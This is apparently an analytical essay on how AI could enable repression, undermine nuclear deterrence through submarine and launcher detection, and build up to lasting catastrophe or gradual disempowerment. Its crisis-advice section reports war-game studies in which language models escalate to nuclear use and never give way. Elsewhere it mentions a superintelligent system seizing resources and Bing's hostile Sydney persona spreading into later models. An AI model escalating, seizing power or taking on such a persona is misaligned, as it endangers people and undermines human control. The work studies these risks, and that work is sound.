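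In August 2024, army generals in Bangladesh decided that their troops would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew, according to Reuters, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country the next day.

Soldiers' refusal doesn't always save the protesters. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but the government replaced him and found others willing to go, who killed at least several hundred people. Bahrain's rulers survived the 2011 uprising with security forces recruited partly abroad and with help from Saudi troops. Rulers could therefore get around soldiers' consciences long before drones. Soldiers may also abandon a ruler because they expect him to fall anyway, in which case their refusal is partly a result of the uprising's success.

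Machines would still help a ruler by reducing the number of people who must stay loyal. Suppose he can spend $100 million a year on bonuses. He can give 10,000 soldiers $10,000 each, or 500 drone operators and technicians $200,000 each. He can also choose the 500 more carefully, and they never have to face the crowd in person.

The machines would still need people to maintain and command them. The US Air Force has said it needs about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. Small drones need far fewer. Suppose a government keeps 1,000 of them over a city around the clock, each flying for half an hour at a time, and automatic stations recharge them. That makes 48,000 flights a day. If one flight in 500 ends with a fault that takes an hour to repair, 12 technicians working eight hours a day could do all the repairs. The government would also need batteries, spare parts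 and chips, which it might have to import, and people to give the orders.

Holding a city takes many soldiers and police, who search flats, guard prisoners and keep water plants running. Current drones can do almost none of this work. James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that governments and occupying armies had often needed about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants to restore order in a difficult place, or 20,000 for a city of a million.

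Ground robots are improving. One armed with a machine gun held a Ukrainian position for about six weeks in 2025, according to Ukraine's Third Army Corps. But soldiers controlled it remotely and serviced it every couple of days. Air power alone did not save Syria's government, which had bombed its own cities for years but collapsed within two weeks in late 2024 when its ground troops stopped fighting.

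A ruler may not need to hold a whole city to stop an uprising, though. Many uprisings depend on a crowd staying in one central square for days or weeks, and clearing a square is much easier than governing a city. Remote-controlled drones could already attack such a crowd. In 2018, Israel dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border. But nobody has documented a government putting down an uprising with autonomous weapons.

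Relying on a few specialists also creates a new weakness. An engineer with access to the control software might disable the whole fleet, which is far more than one soldier can do by refusing an order. The specialists could also turn the fleet against the ruler. Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth.

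## Can sensors and AI expose the nuclear weapons meant to survive a first strike?

Software that ranks missile batteries as bombing targets might also help find an enemy's nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have been careful with one another for decades, largely because none could expect to find and destroy all of a major rival's weapons at once. Dafoe's fourth channel concerns the loss of that protection.

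### Why do states hide nuclear weapons?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the harm it would suffer outweigh what it would gain. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on a secure second strike, which is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce, an attack aimed at destroying an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used, threatens that ability. No sane leader would order such an attack if the victim could still destroy even a few of the attacker's cities.

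Concrete silos protect missiles from anything short of a near-direct hit, but silo locations are well known and modern warheads are accurate. States therefore also hide weapons. A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden, often for months at a time. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that Britain relies on submarines alone. The United States has submarines, silos and bombers but no missile trucks, because voters would not have accepted nuclear weapons on their roads.

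In Dafoe's scenario, pattern recognition applied to satellite and undersea data reveals most of the submarines and trucks, while faster missiles leave leaders less time to decide whether an attack is real. A missile takes up to half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that a submarine could fire one on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. (Hypersonic gliders are not much faster than ballistic missiles, which already fly at about 20 times the speed of sound. But they fly lower, so ground radar detects them later, and they can turn, which makes their target harder to predict.)

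### How can a navy find a submarine?

Sound travels further in water than light or radar waves, as the engineer David Stupples points out, so navies mostly search for submarines by sound. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of machinery and propellers. This doesn't alert the submarine, but one set of microphones usually reveals only the direction of the noise.

The distance at which a submarine can be detected varies widely. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands that Chinese submarines can use to reach the Pacific. The study estimated that a large American array on the seabed could detect a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometres away, depending on the conditions and the kind of sound. An array towed behind a ship could detect one from only 1 to 6 kilometres away.

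With active sonar, a navy sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine and measure its distance. One type has a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres in the Yellow Sea, but the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away and so has warning. Navies can partly solve this by placing silent receivers far from the source, because the submarine can then locate the source but not the receivers.

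A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. Because the distortion falls with the cube of the distance, detecting a submarine at 6 kilometres, as some people claim new quantum sensors could, would take a sensor 216 (6³) times as sensitive, other things being equal. Stefanick adds that decoys would fool such a sensitive instrument very easily.

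Satellites can look for traces of submarines on the sea surface. A moving submarine stirs up water, which can change the pattern of small waves at the surface, and radar can detect that change through cloud and at night. But the traces fade quickly when the wind is strong or the submarine is slow and deep, as missile submarines on patrol are. A satellite could also shine a laser into the sea and measure the light that comes back. Pimpale writes that some lasers could reach submarines down to 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Cloud covers 50% to almost 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season.

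AI could help with each of these methods, but each also has a limit that better software doesn't remove.

| Method | What AI can add | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Picks faint machine noises out of the background | Very quiet submarines, noisy seas |
| Active sonar | Separates submarines from rocks, wrecks and fish | The pulse warns the submarine |
| Magnetic sensors | Subtracts natural variation in the field | Range of a kilometre or so |
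| Radar satellites | Separates submarine traces from ship wakes and waves | Slow, deep submarines leave little trace |
| Laser satellites | Picks weak reflections out of scattered light | Cloud, depth, any object of similar size |
| Merging the signals | Joins weak clues into a track | False alarms and decoys |

Scientific American describes a simple use of AI in passive sonar. Researchers recorded cargo ships off California with 28 underwater microphones and trained a program on the recordings and the ships' true positions. The program then did very well at locating ships in new recordings. But cargo ships are loud and broadcast their positions, so training data are plentiful. A navy has far fewer recordings of a rival's newest submarine and rarely knows exactly where the submarine was. Stefanick found that neural networks for sonar still get worse as the signal gets fainter, and that they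 work best when combined with conventional models of ocean physics.

Analysts can merge signals using Bayesian search (Finabel, 2026). A computer generates many possible paths for a submarine, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities whenever a new signal arrives. But passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from other kinds, so a navy may spend weeks following the wrong one.

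False alarms are the bigger problem. Suppose computers check a million patches of sea every hour and wrongly report a submarine in one of every 10,000. They would produce 100 false contacts an hour while searching for perhaps ten submarines, and some of those contacts would line up by chance into a plausible path. Stefanick explains that once false alarms pass a certain density, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. At that point, the extra compute allowed in Dafoe's thought experiment would no longer help.

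Extra sensors are more useful because they can supply independent evidence, but covering the ocean would take many of them. Stefanick considered a fleet of underwater drones that would follow submarines in relays. Even if the drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres without being detected, which he thinks unlikely, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in repair or in transit.

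The sea is also changing in ways that help submarines hide. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines, has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in power. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warmer water changes how sound travels, shortening detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

### Is finding most of the submarines enough?

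Dafoe spoke of revealing most of the hidden weapons, but an attacker needs to find practically all of them. Winter-Levy said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If each of n submarines is found with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is

pⁿ

If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, its chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It would usually find at least nine, but there is a 40% chance that at least one would go undetected and survive. If the attacker also has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine it finds, its chance of destroying all ten falls to about 36%.

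The calculation changes if the submarines share a weakness. Suppose all ten have the same type of pump, and a new program can recognise its sound. The program will then tend to find all of them or none. The table compares independent detection with two cases in which a common cause determines whether all the submarines are found or none are, either half of the time or always.

| Chance of finding each submarine | All ten found, independent | All ten found, common cause half the time | All ten found, common cause always |
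|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Correlation therefore helps the attacker, even though the average number of survivors stays the same. It also makes failure much worse, because in the last column an attacker who misses one submarine misses all ten. A cautious defender can reduce the correlation by varying its submarines' designs, routes and depths.

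The exponent mainly helps large fleets. Britain has four missile submarines but usually keeps only one at sea, and satellites can see the ones in port. In that case n is 1, so a 95% chance of finding the submarine at sea is a 95% chance of finding the whole hidden force. Asia Times similarly argues that China's deterrent at sea is brittle when only one submarine is on patrol.

Whether one surviving submarine is enough to deter an attacker depends on how much the attacker is willing to lose and on its missile defences. If the submarine fires 100 warheads and the defences stop 90% of them, ten still arrive. No country has defences that good against a large attack. Winter-Levy cited an estimate that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

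Searching also takes time. Stefanick worked through a case in which ten American attack submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese missile submarines, each of which patrols a known area of 600,000 square kilometres. Every hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometres. Two hunters together sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so they need about 63 days to cover one area. Because the target moves, it may slip into water they have already searched, and the chance of having found it after t days is roughly

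1 − e^(−t/63)

That comes to about 95% after 180 days. The chance of finding all five is then 77%, compared with only about 10% after 60 days. These figures overstate the hunters' chances, because Stefanick assumed that there would be no false alarms and that nobody would try to stop the hunters.

They also show that if better sonar software doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10% to about 45%. That is a large gain from a modest improvement, but a two-month search is too slow for a surprise attack, and the hunters would have to keep following every submarine they found until they had found the last.

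### Will the oceans become transparent?

*Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (Australian National University, 2020), gives the strongest warning. It used intelligence-analysis software to combine judgements about broad areas of future science, and concluded that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. Western navies made their submarines many times quieter during the Cold War, but Bradbury and colleagues expected future countermeasures to reduce the chance of detection only from "very likely" to "likely", and thought staying hidden might become impossible.

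This approach can allow for inventions that nobody has thought of yet, which an engineer examining existing sensors cannot do, but it doesn't identify a sensor that would work. A successful first strike also requires more than a transparent ocean, because one country would have to track every enemy submarine at the same moment. And the forecast depends on three decades of scientific progress, whereas Dafoe's claim was about much wider use of the AI that already existed.

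Stefanick reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the next 20 years. He argues that new technology protects missile submarines more than it threatens them, because it works best close to home. Russia and China keep their submarines in nearby seas, where they can lay cables on the seabed, use loud active sonar freely and fly patrols under the cover of their own air defences. The defenders also hunt any American submarine that enters these waters. If the American submarine would need 60 days on average to find its target, and the defenders' sensors would need 20 days on average to find the American submarine, the defenders would succeed first three times out of four.

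Decoys also help submarines avoid detection. Russia has been developing Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. A navy can record one of its own submarines and play the sound through an underwater loudspeaker. American submarines hardly need such protection, because they can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific.

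Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. His findings support only one part of Dafoe's scenario, pattern recognition in sound, and undercut most of what Dafoe expected of satellites at sea.

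Pimpale is more worried, for economic reasons. He argues that first strikes have been impractical because the necessary equipment was too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of designing and making it tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then buy fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors faster than its rival could buy countermeasures. The argument depends on AI that can do most of an aerospace engineer's work, so it mainly concerns AI better than today's. Some countermeasures, such as the loudspeaker, are also cheap, which counts against the argument.

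Reports from China have made the danger sound closer. In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study of an AI system that combines data from sonar buoys, radar and measurements of the water to find submarines. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reported that only one submarine in 20 would escape it. The figure comes from computer simulations, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that such a fully networked system seemed optimistic for now. DW also raised the possibility that such announcements are psychological warfare.

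Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, objected that a 5% survival rate would require layers of connected sensors and a lot of data on the sound of each target. Asia Times reported that they saw no proof that China had built and tested such a system. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* notes that publications sympathetic to China regularly promote unverified claims of technical progress. Even if the 95% detection rate were real, the chance of finding all ten submarines would be only 60%. Helicopters also drop buoys over a limited area, so the searchers must already know roughly where to look.

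China is nevertheless building sensors under its "Transparent Ocean" plan, which has five layers, from microphones on the seabed to satellites, and uses AI to merge the data. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission in February that the system was still in development and that AI was unlikely to make the whole ocean transparent, because communicating under water is difficult. But he expected the system to become a threat to American submarines near China over time. Erickson (2026) likewise finds that China is improving at detecting submarines close to its coast but remains much weaker further out. American missile submarines can stay further out because their missiles fly thousands of kilometres. The network therefore threatens American attack submarines more than it threatens America's ability to retaliate, and it may make China's own missile submarines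 safer.

The Cold War gives the best reason not to be complacent. The US Navy often followed Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said the navy had known exactly where they were. The public knew little of this at the time, and today's public research can't rule out a similar secret advantage. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead, because Russian and Chinese submarines have become much quieter. On the evidence available, large fleets with access to the open ocean look safe for the next two decades, but a small fleet that must leave port through a narrow strait is more vulnerable.

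### Are missiles on trucks easier to find?

Radar and cameras work far better on land than under water, so mobile missiles fit Dafoe's scenario more closely than submarines do. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers had weakened both traditional ways of protecting nuclear weapons. Better guidance has made hardened silos vulnerable, and better sensors are making weapons harder to hide. Pimpale builds on their work on accuracy, adding that precise, low-yield warheads might cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could make a leader less reluctant to order it.

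In 2017, AI could already do tasks like recognising a truck in a picture. Winter-Levy pointed out that China parades its mobile missile launchers through Beijing, which gives anyone images to train AI on. The United States probably has more satellite pictures than its analysts can look at, so existing software could speed up the search for launchers.

Finding a mobile launcher once is not enough to target it, because it moves. If it travels at a constant speed, the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since the last picture, and so does the number of warheads needed to cover that area.

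| Time from last picture to impact | Distance the launcher may have moved | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 km | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 44 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 178 |
| 3 hours | 120 km | 1,600 |

The time between satellite pictures therefore matters a great deal. Stefanick estimates that existing satellites together can look at most parts of the ocean every few hours or more often, and many of them also pass over land. A three-hour gap is too long to be useful to an attacker, but more satellites of the same kind would shorten it, which is the kind of scaling Dafoe had in mind. Even under constant watch, launchers could move during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, unless the attacker could correct its aim on the way or fire from much closer. AI could also shrink the area an attacker must target by learning which roads and shelters the launchers use.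 If it ruled out nine-tenths of the land, the attacker would need 18 warheads after an hour instead of 178.

The defender has cheap countermeasures. Lalwani listed tunnels, bridges, nets over roads, and movement at night or under cloud, although radar satellites have made darkness and cloud less useful. A country can also build decoys. If it has 100 real launchers and the attacker needs five warheads for each, the attacker must use 500. Adding 300 convincing decoys raises the number to 2,000, more than the United States has deployed. In a war, the defender could also shoot down satellites and move its launchers during the gap in coverage.

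Mobile missile launchers have proved hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in open desert for weeks, and a survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors are far better now, so a small country that relies on a few dozen mobile launchers, as North Korea largely does, has good reason to worry. Russia is less vulnerable because an attacker would have to destroy its mobile launchers, submarines and silos within the same few minutes.

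### Could the fear of exposure be enough to cause a war?

A first strike makes sense only if the attacker is almost certain of finding every weapon. Sensors and AI can make a defender doubt that its weapons are safe long before they can give an attacker that certainty. Pimpale expects states to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning if they merely believe that AI will weaken their deterrent. Launch on warning means firing after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed.

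*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. States that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike can keep AI away from dangerous decisions. A state that fears losing that ability may automate its early warning, or authorize commanders in advance to launch without an order from the top. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a malfunction. A more automated system might have no one to make that judgment. An AI for detecting attacks would also have to learn mostly from simulations, since there have been no real nuclear missile attacks to train it on.

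The extra danger can be large even if no submarine is ever found. Suppose that a serious false alarm happens once every ten years, and that leaders with time to check would respond to one in 100 by launching. The chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years is then about 5%. If shorter deadlines raised that to five in 100, it would be about 22%. (Nobody knows the true figures.)

Shadowing submarines could be dangerous in a crisis too. Asia Times describes how China might feel forced to launch the missiles on its submarines if it thought American forces were about to sink them. An American captain might only be hunting ordinary attack submarines, which passive sonar can't reliably distinguish from missile submarines.

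There are good arguments on the other side. Leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons, and armed forces want systems that work, so both may be slow to automate the most dangerous decisions. Uncertainty also restrains attackers. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with complete certainty the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could test such a system on a real enemy without starting a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the matter, because states have barely begun to use modern AI in their nuclear forces.

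### What happens when AI gives advice in a crisis?

AI could also affect a crisis by advising decision-makers. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, think it inevitable that existing systems will soon contribute more directly to decisions about whether to go to war. They worry more about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output, than about machines escaping control. A leader might mistake a language model's imitation of considered judgement for the real thing.

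In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave in simulated crises. They had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries, which could negotiate, trade, arm or attack. All five models escalated in some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The most erratic model lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

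Newer models have not behaved more peacefully. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying if faster missiles impose deadlines on real leaders.

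These games exaggerate the danger in some respects. A model may treat the task as fiction, and listing nuclear weapons among the options encourages their use. People also escalate in war games, so models need to be compared with them. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much of the overall strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the details of the scenario.

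The models in these studies mostly made decisions themselves, whereas a real AI adviser's influence would depend on whether people followed its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those with more knowledge were more careful. The experiment did not test decisions about nuclear weapons made within minutes. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but they did not settle how much a human's decision could rely on a machine's advice.

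## Could these risks add up to a lasting catastrophe?

Of Dafoe's four channels, the one that leads to nuclear war could end in catastrophe fastest. The other three work over years. Mass unemployment, monopolies and police states have all done great damage before, and many societies have recovered from them. AI would change that only if it made the damage harder to undo, and how much harder depends on which of these outcomes occurs.

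| Outcome | Example | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm that people can recover from | A depression after sudden job losses | A large shock that leaves enough people, knowledge and institutions to rebuild |
| Lasting loss of freedom or equality | A police state that outlives its founders | A way to stop citizens and rival states from undoing it for generations |
| Extinction or permanent loss of human influence | Everybody dies, or people live on but can never again decide how society runs | A cause that reaches every country, and a reason why nobody could ever reverse it |

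Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the chance of a permanent outcome as

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where E is the permanent outcome, C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids any permanent outcome after such a catastrophe. Suppose that C has a 10% chance of happening this century and that Q is 95%. (These figures are invented.) Catastrophes then contribute 0.5% to the risk. If there is also a 1% chance that people lose control gradually, without any catastrophe, the total is 1.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from a process with no disaster in it.

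Sienicki and Sienicki accept that AI systems can do wide damage without being superintelligent, for example when many organisations share a model and its errors. But they say this doesn't establish that current or moderately capable systems can cause an existential catastrophe. To show that, someone would have to describe a credible path to a permanent loss and explain why people could not recover along the way.

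### Many small harms, then a shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two paths to lasting catastrophe. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue its own goal. An accumulative risk is a build-up of smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

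Her scenario takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and people censor themselves because someone may be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

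Parts of this scenario need AI better than today's. For example, AI systems in the scenario maintain and improve themselves, so new jobs never appear in large numbers. Other parts, such as automated surveillance and AI-assisted cyberattacks, already exist on a smaller scale.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how the harms would make one another worse. Several of them reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated crises use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private clinics and gated communities have less reason to fix public problems, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

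A simple model shows how this could create a breaking point. Let D be the share of its capacity to cope that a society has lost. AI does new damage, h, each year, and society repairs some of the old damage. Repairs require both something to repair and working institutions to do it, so

yearly change in D = h − rD(1 − D)

where r measures how good the society is at repairs. If r is 0.4, the results are as follows.

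| New damage each year | Lost capacity settles at | Collapse starts above | Sudden shock needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15% | 85% | about 70 points |
| 9 points | 34% | 66% | about 32 points |
| 11 points | It never settles | – | None |

When the yearly damage rises from 5 points to 9, a shock less than half as large is enough to cause a collapse. A society that has coped for decades could therefore be much closer to the edge than it looks. (Nobody has measured h or r for a real society.)

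The accumulative argument still lacks a reason why a collapse would be permanent. In the model, D falls from any level below 100% once new damage stops, so even a collapsed society rebuilds. A permanent collapse would require harm that never stops or the loss of every means of repair.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives Covid as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2021. The same connections helped get vaccines to billions of people.

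### What if institutions no longer needed people?

People could also lose control of society without any collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Businesses sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. If AI did all this work, institutions could serve people's interests less and less without anyone planning it.

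Some steps in this argument would hold if AI stopped improving today, and others would not.

| Premise | If AI stayed at its present level |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and consent | Unchanged, because this is a claim about politics |
| AI replaces people in most of these roles | Only partly true. The full premise assumes AI that beats people at nearly all cognitive work |
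| Institutions then have less reason to serve people | True only as far as AI has replaced them |
| AI makes it easier to profit from things that are bad for people, such as addictive products | Already true to some extent |
| Pressures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another | Possible, but weaker while people keep most of their roles |
| The loss becomes global and permanent | Assumes much further progress |

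These risks can reinforce each other through money and influence. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to win friendlier laws that raise its profits further. Fixing the economic problem can also create a political one. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still meet their basic needs, but they rely on the government for money while it no longer relies on them for tax revenue.

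Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful cultural ideas have had a natural limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. AI could spread ideas without needing human followers. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the text that developers use for training. Later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting, though the harm was small.

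*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes how something similar could happen at work. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects values the people would not have chosen by themselves. If such teams outcompete people working without AI, more of the economy's output will reflect those values.

The first premise is open to doubt. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens less. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001, using data from 113 countries, that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has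 remained one.

People with little economic leverage have also gained rights. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, at considerable economic cost, after a long moral campaign at home. Slave revolts mattered too, so enslaved people had some leverage. If conscience and votes matter apart from economic need, people without jobs could still use their votes to make the rich share their wealth. Inequality under a working democracy would then be much easier to reverse than a dictatorship that no longer needs its people.

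*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a point-by-point reply, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated but considers the overall threat worth some attention. In a narrower version that is easier to defend, a few people own or command the AI that replaces everyone else, so humans still run society but most people have no say in it. That requires much less capable AI, and it would be a lasting loss of freedom and equality even though humanity as a whole would keep control.

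### How job loss and surveillance could combine

Suppose 1,000 workers bring in $1 million a day for their employer, and their union can afford to strike for 30 days. A strike that stops all work costs the employer $30 million in revenue, so the union can demand good terms. If AI can keep 60% of the work going, the same strike costs only $12 million. The union has lost three-fifths of its leverage, even if the employer never lays anyone off.

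As income shifts from wages to profits, the government comes to rely on a few large companies for tax revenue, and they can threaten to invest elsewhere if it raises their taxes. Workers have less leverage over the government, because a general strike would cost the treasury less than before.

People who can't win by striking can still protest in the streets. But if most people live on state payments and the police can use cameras to identify everyone in a crowd, the government can stop the payments of anyone who turns up. It would need both the payments and the cameras to do this. Officials in Zhengzhou did something similar with health codes in 2022. With less opposition, companies and the government could automate more work, which would weaken the next strike further.

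| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI weakens strikes | Employment has fallen among young people in exposed jobs, but Hollywood writers won limits on AI by striking |
| Governments depend less on workers' taxes | None yet from AI, and disputed evidence from oil states |
| Surveillance deters protest | Strong in Xinjiang, indirect elsewhere in China |
| Weaker opposition leads to more automation | Companies lobby against AI rules, but nobody has measured the effect |

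If each of the four links had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance of holding. The real odds are unknown, but all four links could hold with today's AI. The first is probably getting stronger. Language models were poor substitutes for scriptwriters when Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and a union striking now would face better substitutes.

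### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Their scenarios show people mostly looking on, when in reality people organise. For example, English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

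These cases support him only in part. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile machines stayed. The farm labourers did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Resistance can therefore change how people use a technology, but the Luddites' defeat shows that its success depends heavily on whether soldiers will act against the protesters.

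Organising also requires some agreement about the threat, and workers who don't know whether AI will replace them or raise their pay have no obvious side to join. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that models differ widely in their forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable, which may explain why public opinion remains unsettled.

Jedlička's better argument is that countries differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. They would answer that countries that hold back on AI will lose out to those that don't. That answer is weaker if AI stops improving, because a cautious country would then fall behind by a limited amount instead of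 falling further behind every year.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has been resilient because its many parts fail for different reasons. If the same few AI models ran governments and companies everywhere, humanity would lose some of that protection, even if countries kept different laws.

Institutions can also learn. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that standards and regulators made aviation and medicine safer, but add that institutions can improve and still fall behind. In the model above, raising r from 0.4 to 0.6 stabilizes even the society that suffers 11 points of new damage a year, at about 24% lost capacity. But there is little evidence that such learning is under way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to make societies more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

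The harms may also offset one another. Bales concedes that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation and that AI could make governments more capable. He set such effects aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. His paper can therefore show that a catastrophe is conceivable, but not that it is likely.

Some of the harms even work against each other. People without jobs have more time to protest and no employer to fear, so unemployment could undo some of what surveillance achieves. In Kasirzadeh's scenario governments become too weak to keep order, while Kulveit and colleagues fear governments so strong that nobody can challenge them. One country can't suffer fully from both at once. Bales suggests that different countries might face different problems, or that disorder might lead to an authoritarian coup.

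### How could anyone tell that a loss was permanent?

Slow harms are hard to detect. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons: no single event attracts attention, other causes are at work at the same time, and researchers must decide what to measure and for how long. One study they cite found that the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some teenagers and negative for others, so an average could hide both effects. In a four-week trial of chatbots, the kind of chatbot people were given made no significant difference, but people who chose to use theirs more fared worse. The chatbot may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more.

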